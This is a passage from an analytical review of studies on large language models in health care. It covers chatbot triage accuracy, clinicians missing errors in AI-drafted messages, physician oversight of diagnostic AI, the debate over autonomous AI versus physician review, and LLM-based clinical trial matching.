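Participants missed out on some of the models' knowledge because they didn't give the models all the relevant facts. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added any more. But participants missed out on even more by not using relevant conditions that a model had already mentioned. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions, much like the Nigerian health workers.

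The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone who always followed GPT-4o's answer to the full scenario would have chosen the wrong level of care in about a third of cases.

All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking questions and explaining their advice. The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine having symptoms. Someone with a real, sudden headache might describe it more carefully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

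Developers can't use medical exam questions or simulated patients as a substitute for testing with real users. In several scenarios, a model got over 80% of the related MedQA questions right while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with LLMs playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants, and did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

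### Emergencies and the dispute over ChatGPT Health

In an emergency, there may be no time to correct bad advice. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, from January 9 to 11, 2026. It had just launched and ran on a thinking version of GPT-5-mini. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether someone else had given the patient misleading reassurance or alarm. ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency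 department now.

In the widely reported result, ChatGPT Health **under-triaged** 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That is 33 of 64 responses, but all 64 came from two scenarios. It under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) in 5 of 32. The researchers also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Across all six scenarios, the rate was 17%, so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

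The asthma responses are still worrying. When the patient's results included a raised carbon dioxide level, ChatGPT Health identified it as an early sign of poor ventilation but then discounted it, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences.

The product's suicide warnings were also inconsistent. A banner linking to a US crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of 16 when the message also included normal lab results. Ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts never triggered the banner. In a separate benchmark, *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

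OpenAI objected to the design of the ChatGPT Health study. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of [ChatGPT Health's] performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions, whereas the study required a single recommendation from a single message.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format mattered. They ran the 60 vignettes, in one basic variant each, on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not on ChatGPT Health. They used both the original wording and a version rewritten in a patient's words, and the models answered either with a letter or in free text. Two LLMs converted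 the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording and answer format | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original wording, free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |

The same models thus under-triaged three times as often in one format as in another. With patient-style messages, every free-text answer scored as a miss was one level too low, in the 24-to-48-hour category, although the advice was often more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical answer told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check, and no single letter captures all of that advice. An earlier version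 of the paper claimed that natural conversation rescues triage, but the revised version withdraws this claim because free-text answers to patient-style messages scored worst.

This reply gives good reason not to treat 51.6% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. When the asthma vignette included test results and the models had to answer in the original format, all six other models chose the emergency department every time. ChatGPT Health chose it in only 3 of 16 responses, none of them to the basic variant that the other models saw. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team disputes that this patient needed to go immediately, but the original study's three physicians classed the case as a clear emergency.

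A conditional plan also protects patients only if they follow it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study of a triage tool during the COVID-19 surge. Of the patients the tool classed as emergencies, 53% did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The review found no serious adverse events that researchers attributed to AI triage, but two of its studies covered only 126 and 581 assessments.

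*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* also reports under-triage in later models answering respiratory questions. Of 50 high-risk responses per model, the number under-triaged was 4 for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Assuming independent responses, even ChatGPT-5.5's result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2 to 19%. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, a product built for patients met its preset limit for sending people to unnecessarily urgent care but did not meet its limits for under-triage.

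### What a complete history hides

Most of these benchmarks give the model a history in which someone has already selected the relevant facts. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that such tests can't measure triage safety, because much of triage is finding out what the patient hasn't mentioned.

In one example, a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, which would suggest a subarachnoid hemorrhage, and the chatbot doesn't ask. It lists tension headache and migraine first and advises routine follow-up, which is reasonable given what she told it. With so little information, a clinician should consider more possibilities, ask about warning signs and be quicker to refer. A test that mentions the sudden onset at the start can't show whether a model would do any of this, so a model that always asks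 about onset could get the same score as one that never does.

In a study of 1,000 simulated headache consultations, models identified the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time when given a complete history. When the researchers cut the information to 20%, the rate at which the models identified that it was too early to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and their range of possible diagnoses didn't widen.

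Studies with real patients often exclude the hard cases. 100 urgent care patients answered questions from AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, but only after clinic staff had ruled out anyone who needed emergency care. Another system, designed for autonomous primary care, matched the clinician's diagnosis in 96.3% of cases where its confidence passed a preset threshold and in 87.0% of cases below it.

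Sivanathan and colleagues are right about what complete histories can't test, but they go too far in claiming that missing information has no effect on a model's confidence. In the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of free-text answers to patient-style messages made urgent care conditional on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a question. ChatGPT Health also became more cautious when Ramaswamy and colleagues left out examination findings and test results. For patients who could safely have stayed at home, it recommended more care than they needed, usually a doctor's appointment, in 95% of responses without this information and 34% with it. However, a missing throat swab is easier to notice than a symptom detail the patient never mentions. If a patient doesn't say how suddenly a headache began, nothing in the message shows that a fact is missing,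 so the model has to ask without a cue.

Simply telling a model to ask more questions may not help. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompting for more history lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. The structure of the interview seems to matter more. They also cite a randomized study of 13,917 people in which chatbots that conducted a systematic symptom interview before offering a diagnosis did better than chatbots that let the user lead. That study measured accuracy on everyday illness, so it doesn't show that a structured interview catches rare emergencies.

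Sivanathan and colleagues want future tests to withhold facts deliberately and to penalize missed emergencies heavily, while still counting needless referrals. They would also require evidence that results with simulated patients predict results with real ones. In the study by Bean and colleagues, they did not. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that another LLM doesn't have to make up replies to the model's questions. Such a script could test whether those questions cover how suddenly the headache began, but not whether the patient then goes to the hospital.

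## Whether reviewing clinicians catch the model's errors

In principle, a clinician who reads a model's advice before it reaches the patient should stop mistakes that the patient can't recognize. In Kenya, officers at least partly adopted nearly six in ten of an early tool's harmful recommendations, but this figure is hard to interpret because they often did so just by leaving their own plan unchanged. Experiments are more useful if researchers gave clinicians finished output, knew which parts were wrong, and counted the errors clinicians missed.

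### Drafted replies to patients

In some health systems, an LLM now drafts replies to the messages patients send their doctors through an online portal, and the clinician edits the draft, discards it or sends it unchanged. Doctors worried early on about drafts going out unchecked. In TechTarget's report on a 2024 Mass General Brigham study, the radiation oncologist Danielle Bitterman said her team had "concerns about the potential risks" of building LLMs into messaging systems, even though the study suggested the models could relieve overfull inboxes.

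Biro and colleagues tested the safeguard itself in a 2025 simulation, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty practicing primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 drafted replies to fictional patients. Four drafts contained an error:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
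- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only five flagged the error in the draft about a child with ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts. If the average miss rate held in practice and one draft in 50 had a serious error, about one in 75 would still reach patients with a serious error after review.

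Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the mistake in. Edits are therefore poor evidence of checking, although *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance, the amount of text a clinician changes, among the field's common measures. The physicians' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they caught errors, since 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

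The study was small, the researchers chose the errors, and missing one could not have harmed a patient. It also had no comparison group of physicians answering the same messages without drafts, some of whom might have missed the ketoacidosis too. But errors in real drafts are probably rarer than four in 18, and Biro and colleagues suspect that physicians missed so many errors because most of the drafts were fine. If so, physicians reviewing a better model's drafts would be even less vigilant.

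*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a New York health system through the record system's audit logs and found that they used 19.4% of drafts in live use. The low rate does not necessarily reflect skepticism, because the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never received an answer. Clinicians can also discard a draft because it is useless or because they would rather write their own, and neither reason shows that they would notice a dangerous one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, whose researchers warn that correcting faulty drafts can use up the time the tool was supposed to save.

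### Physicians trained to expect mistakes

Reviewers might catch more errors if they learned how LLMs fail. For a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, conventional references or both. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to look at the model's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

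Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments graded the diagnoses, the supporting reasoning and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. Only half of the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group were wrong, so if both groups did equally well on the cases with correct advice, the wrong advice lowered scores on the remaining cases by roughly 28 points.

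The researchers attribute the whole difference to automation bias, but their design doesn't support this because the control group received correct advice rather than no advice. Physicians who would have been wrong without advice but right with correct advice count towards the 14 points just as much as those who would have been right had they not followed the model's error. The result for the patient is the same, but only the second group did worse because of the model, and counting them requires an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included such a baseline and found that wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below it.

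Experienced clinicians catch more of a model's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

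### A system designed around review

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, a version of Google's chatbot AMIE in which a physician must approve all medical advice. One AI agent takes the patient's history by text chat, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it down. A second agent screens every reply and rewrites any that contain advice specific to the patient. When the chat ends, a third agent writes a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads the note alongside the full transcript, makes any edits, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

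Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, each run once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to take the history without giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had produced them, and independent physicians graded the results. Google funded the study.

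| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning symptoms covered in the history | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Consultations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first (graded by an LLM) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted by the reviewer, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
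| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

The human groups were doing an unfamiliar job in an unfamiliar format, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates their performance. The last row matters more here because it compares the model's work before and after review. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. Independent graders also judged that the reviewer had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The researchers had told the reviewers to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient.

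Part of this is probably regression towards the mean, since a note that starts out very good has more room to get worse. Reviewers and graders may also have had different ideas of what the note was for. Reviewers often cut g-AMIE's long justification of its diagnosis, which helps a busy colleague but may lower the note's score. They consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or recorded incorrectly. Their edits also improved its follow-up recommendations but worsened its choice of tests. Overall, they were good at checking the note against the transcript but much less reliable at second-guessing the diagnosis.

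Review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. So the arrangement could let one physician look after more patients, even if it adds little accuracy.

A related version of AMIE has since talked to real patients, under much closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat live over a shared screen and could stop it for reasons such as potential harm. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, and their clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

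The supervisors never stopped a chat, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. They did step in three times, to ask about symptoms of a possible emergency, to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct a date AMIE got wrong. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician, and its first choice matched that diagnosis in 55. In about half of the cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. It was the opinion of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list, so some of the agreement could be due to the list's influence on the clinician.

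Of the 60 clinicians who returned a survey about a visit, 16 said they hadn't had a chance to look at the transcript or summary beforehand. A workflow that depends on someone reading the AI's output has to allow for cases where no one has read it.

### The argument that a reviewer makes things worse

If the model is better than the physician, a physician who overrules it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla use this point to argue for autonomous AI in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 JAMA essay. They write that hybrid care, with humans in the loop to correct the AI's errors, "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

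Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects a third of its errors, about the rate in Biro's simulation, but overrules 5% of its correct answers.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (900) | 855 stay right | 45 become wrong |
| Model wrong (100) | 67 stay wrong | 33 become right |

The model alone is right in 900 cases, and the model and reviewer together are right in 888. This reviewer would improve on the model alone only if they overruled fewer than 33 (3.7%) of its 900 correct answers. With a model that makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the limit falls to about 0.7%.

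This sum again weights all errors equally. If the 33 corrections include a heart attack the model missed, and the 45 mistaken overrulings mostly lead to an extra blood test, the reviewer is still worth having.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence behind the essay. The central source is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Where people alone did better than the AI, combining the two improved results. Where the AI alone did better, adding a person made results significantly worse than the AI's. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physician-AI teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone nor surpassed the best of clinicians". That finding is too weak to support the essay's argument, because a team that doesn't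 outperform the AI may still do as well as it.

In a well-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 US physicians on written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to an LLM had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group. However, the physicians with access chose whether and how to use the LLM rather than reviewing a finished answer, so the gap between their scores and the model's reflects what they asked it as well as what they overruled.

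Emanuel and colleagues attribute physicians' overruling of good advice to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest in highly trained experts. Automation bias is the opposite error, but the same reviewer can make both, overruling good advice in one case and accepting bad advice in the next, as the Kenyan officers seem to have done. Emanuel and colleagues add that physicians who rely on AI lose skills, as documented in endoscopists. Deskilling would make reviewers worse over time, but it would also leave fewer people able to take over when the model fails.

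All of this assumes that the AI is consistently better at the task, and the essay's evidence for that is thinner. Much of it comes from comparisons that put physicians at a disadvantage. Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians in 56 difficult cases, but the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. AMIE outperformed physicians across 159 consultations, but these were simulated. In a table of such comparisons, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) warns that most of them use vignettes and tidy case narratives and don't establish safety in real care. The essay's most practical example is a randomized trial of adjusting one drug, a far narrower task than diagnosis. Patients with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than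 56 days under standard care.

The essay itself acknowledges that most of the evidence is simulated, that physicians still match or beat AI in some recent studies, including on cases with atypical features, and that LLMs remain unpredictable under adversarial testing. It forecasts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Two of its authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in both Curai and OpenAI.

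### The reply from organized medicine

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the conclusion. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room, and he disputed that performing a diagnostic test is practicing medicine. An AMA framework released the same week, written with the Digital Medicine Society, lists human connection, clinical judgment and the responsible use of technology as duties that stay with the physician. The American College of Physicians (ACP) had already said that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making" and shouldn't replace physicians' decisions, a position the essay quotes and disagrees with.

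These statements are about what medicine ought to be, and they don't address the finding that reviewers miss errors. Chest pain is also the easiest possible case for the AMA to argue from, and a routine message or a repeat prescription would be harder. The physicians' side has better arguments, two of which bear directly on review.

One reason to require a physician's sign-off is accountability. When a physician signs off on a plan, a patient who comes to harm knows who was responsible, and a licensing board knows whom to investigate. Vedadi and colleagues designed g-AMIE partly to preserve this. With autonomous AI, Axios notes, the question of who is liable for an error is still largely open, and evidence of accuracy doesn't settle it. But as the g-AMIE reviewers showed, being accountable for a decision doesn't make someone good at checking it. A company or medical director could also accept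 liability for a service without anyone approving each decision, so accountability is a stronger argument for having a responsible party than for requiring sign-off on every case.

The other argument is that the physician may know things the record leaves out. Written cases give the physician and the model identical information, which removes the physician's advantage of seeing the patient. In the Boston study, blinded graders found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had no access to the patients' records, while the clinicians could read the chart and examine the patient.

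This argument is much stronger for a clinician who meets the patient than for one who approves a summary. A reviewer who sees only what the model wrote lacks the same information the model lacked, and has less time. Several of g-AMIE's reviewers complained that the software gave them no easy way to contact the patient and ask. Sometimes the missing fact comes out first in the conversation with the AI. While chatting with AMIE, two people in Boston revealed that they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart, one a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health problem.

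In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji sees another reason for caution in medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. In the Kenyan trial, graders rated the care more highly but patients did about the same, which may be the kind of disappointment he has in mind.

### Which kinds of review work better

A warning light has had the clearest experimental success so far. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by the same team as the Pakistani study, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, yellow or red light. The rating averaged the judgments of three LLMs from different model families. The physicians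 who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial doesn't replicate the earlier one, since both groups received flawed advice, and it can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. It also used planted errors. Other models may share an error that a model makes by itself, in which case the light could stay green and reassure the physician about a wrong answer. Still, the idea fits Wu and colleagues' finding on NOHARM that a second and third model made the first one's advice safer.

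Other remedies have less support. Training alone evidently isn't enough, since the trained physicians' scores still fell so far. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. Explanations from the AI don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Putting the source next to the AI's summary probably helps reviewers correct invented details, since g-AMIE's reviewers did so reliably with the transcript in view. It can't help with a question the AI never asked, and omissions made up about three-quarters of the severe errors on NOHARM. Live supervision, as in Boston, lets a physician ask the missing question during the conversation, but it requires one physician per conversation.

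Reviewers in these experiments each judged between a few and 50 cases, so the results can't show how carefully they would read after months of approving nearly everything. A clinic could find out by repeating Biro's test on its own staff, adding a few drafts with known errors to the daily queue and blocking them before they reach a patient. The share of these drafts that reviewers caught would measure the safeguard far better than the share of all drafts they approved.

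## Matching patients to clinical trials

When an LLM searches medical records for people who could join a clinical trial, its most serious mistake may be leaving out someone eligible. A reviewer then has no text to check, whereas reviewers in the experiments on drafted replies could see the text that contained the mistake.

Every trial has inclusion criteria, which a participant must meet (such as a certain tumor stage), and exclusion criteria, which rule people out (such as a recent heart attack). Ordinary software can search ages and laboratory values, but much of the information that determines eligibility is in doctors' free-text notes, so research staff read charts. This first step, **prescreening**, uses only the patient's record. Staff then contact likely candidates, explain the trial and ask for consent. Patients who agree have a formal screening, with examinations, blood tests and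 scans, to determine whether they can join. These later stages catch many false matches, but they can't recover eligible patients whom prescreening missed.

### How TrialGPT builds its list

A research team usually looks for patients to join one trial, but a doctor has one patient and needs to find trials. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the doctor's task with TrialGPT, a system from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that runs mainly on GPT-4.

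Its first step, retrieval, cuts tens of thousands of trials down to a few hundred. The model reads a short patient summary and writes up to 32 search keywords, the most important first. Two search engines, one matching words and the other matching meaning, then rank the trials for each keyword. A trial's score is the sum, over both engines and all keywords, of

1 / (*i* × (*r* + 20)),

where *i* is the keyword's place in the list and *r* is the trial's place in that engine's results. A trial that comes first for the top keyword earns 1/21 from that engine, and one that comes first for the fifth keyword earns 1/105. To keep 90% of the relevant trials, TrialGPT needed only 5.5% of the collection.

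Next, the model checks the patient against each criterion of each remaining trial. It explains how the criterion applies, points to the relevant sentences and chooses a label, such as "not enough information". Three physicians checked 1,015 of these judgments. The model's labels were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 88.7 to 90.0% for the individual physicians.

The last step ranks the trials by combining the labels into one score per trial, using figures such as the share of inclusion criteria met and the model's overall rating. In a small test with six cases and six trials, two doctors screened 42.6% faster with TrialGPT's output than without it.

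All 183 patients in the main evaluation were synthetic, and their summaries averaged roughly 90 to 160 words. A real chart is far longer, and a fact that determines eligibility may be in one old note. *Utilizing Large Language Models for Enhanced Clinical Trial Matching* (Beattie, Neufeld and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on the records of 40 patients. For each criterion, the software passed the model only the five passages that looked most relevant. Some eligible patients failed a criterion because the passage that would have qualified them wasn't among the five. The model also handled dates badly, and was only 65% accurate at judging whether a patient had had a heart attack in the past six months. GPT-4 is long out of date, but any system that searches a chart before judging eligibility can miss eligible patients if the search leaves out a relevant passage.

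### Three models and 341 pairs

The French PANCR-AI study, reported in *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (Claessens, Simon and colleagues, 2026), used the cases of 85 real patients with advanced pancreatic cancer. It paired each patient with the trials that were open when specialists first discussed the case, which gave 341 patient-trial pairs across 12 trials. Two oncologists judged each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. The models received the same case reports and instructions as the oncologists.

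| Model | Eligible pairs found (of 180) | Eligible pairs missed | False matches (of 161) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 166 | 14 | 12 | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 151 | 29 | 13 | 83.9% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 150 | 30 | 12 | 83.3% | 92.6% |

(The paper's own table labels the missed pairs as false matches and vice versa, but only the reading above fits its sensitivities.)

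Mistral's model performed best, which is surprising because it is much smaller than the other two. Claessens and colleagues credit its French training data. Its specificity was as good as the others', so it didn't perform best just by being lenient.

The two oncologists agreed well with each other (kappa 0.83). Kappa for agreement with the final answers works out to about 0.85 for Mistral and 0.75 for the other two models. However, the oncologists' figure seems to count individual criteria rather than whole pairs. Models and oncologists disagreed more often on longer criteria. The models were also poor at judging whether a past illness still mattered or a recent one had resolved. The oncologists took 44.7 hours in total, and the models took about three.

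Patients counted as "eligible" here if nothing in their case report ruled them out. If the report didn't contain enough information to judge a criterion, the researchers counted it in the patient's favor, and they dropped criteria that such reports never cover, such as life expectancy. That is sensible for a first pass, but even a perfect score would not have shown that any patient could enroll. The researchers also excluded 46 of the original 141 patients because their case reports lacked the necessary data. A hospital that relied on such a tool would risk overlooking similar patients before the model made any judgment.

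### The patients nobody reads about

PANCR-AI paired patients only with trials for their own cancer, so more than half of the pairs were eligible. When a hospital searches its records for one trial, eligible patients are usually rare. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 patients are eligible and that the model has 92% sensitivity, like the best model in France, and an assumed specificity of 90%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
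|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| Not eligible | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

Staff now read 133 charts instead of 1,000. Only 28% of the flags are correct, compared with 93% for Mistral's model in PANCR-AI, and almost all of that drop occurs because eligible patients are rare. The tool can still be useful. *Increasing the efficiency of trial-patient matching* reports that a pre-LLM screening program for childhood cancer trials cut the work of finding patients by 85%, even though only 12.6% of its flags were correct.

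Reviewing the 133 flagged charts cannot find the three missed patients, whose charts are among the 867 that nobody opened. Careful staff will remove all 96 false matches, leaving only eligible patients on the list, so the process will look flawless despite those misses. Review can also add to the misses: if staff wrongly discard one in ten of the good matches, another four eligible patients drop out.

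Reviewing a random sample of the rejected charts has limited value. If staff read 100 of the 867 rejected charts, which include three eligible patients, they have about a 31% chance of finding at least one of the three. If staff read 300 rejected charts over time and find no eligible patients, up to 1% of rejected patients could still be eligible, by the rule of three. That is about nine in every batch of 867, and the model's true sensitivity could be as low as 80%.

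In *Translating evidence into practice*, Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) at UT Health San Antonio adapted TrialGPT to find patients for a single trial, running a Mistral model on the hospital's own computers. Experts had read all 149 patients' charts, so the researchers could count how many eligible patients the system missed. It found 9 of the 11 and wrongly flagged 3 other patients. Both missed patients scored about 1.7, just under the cutoff of 2, so an audit focused on near misses would probably have caught them. Such an audit would not reliably catch a patient whose key note the software never retrieved, because that patient's score might not be near the cutoff.

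Manual screening did much worse. A trial screener reviewed 55 of the same patients, all of whom the system had scored as at least moderate matches, and identified only 4 of the 11 eligible ones. This was one trial, and with 11 eligible patients both sensitivities are very uncertain. But the title of a qualitative study of cancer-trial screening, *The Truth Is, We Must Miss Some* (La Rosa, Vaterkowski and colleagues, 2024), suggests that screeners know they miss eligible patients.

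Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomized evaluation of AI-assisted prescreening for cancer trials that supports the same conclusion. Massive Bio, which sells trial matching, reports in *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching* that two research coordinators reviewed 356 lung and colorectal cancer charts, and their accuracy was 76.1% with the AI's help and 71.5% without it. Neither figure is high, so a model that misses 8% of eligible patients may be an improvement on usual practice, even though nobody will learn which patients it missed.

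### A randomized trial of screening

Randomization lets researchers compare how many eligible patients screeners miss without having to identify those patients. If a large group of patients is split at random, both halves should contain about the same number of eligible people, so screeners overlooked more in the half where they found fewer.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, ran such a trial and published it in JAMA in February 2025. They had built RECTIFIER, a tool that retrieves passages from a patient's notes and has an LLM answer questions about each criterion. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that in earlier work on old records, RECTIFIER's accuracy on 13 criteria ranged from 97.9 to 100%, compared with 91.7 to 100% for study staff.

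For the new trial, researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to be screened for a heart failure study either with RECTIFIER or manually. In the RECTIFIER group, staff briefly checked the charts that the tool had marked eligible, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. In the other group, staff read the charts themselves. Navigators who didn't know which group a patient was in then phoned eligible patients and invited them to join.

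| | RECTIFIER plus staff check | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

The main outcome was how quickly patients received an eligibility determination. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 1.78, meaning that at any given time, patients in the RECTIFIER group were found eligible at roughly 1.8 times the rate of those in the manual group. Enrollment rose by about the same factor. The additional matches seem to have been as good as the usual ones, since 7.6% of eligible patients in the RECTIFIER group enrolled, compared with 6.7% in the manual group.

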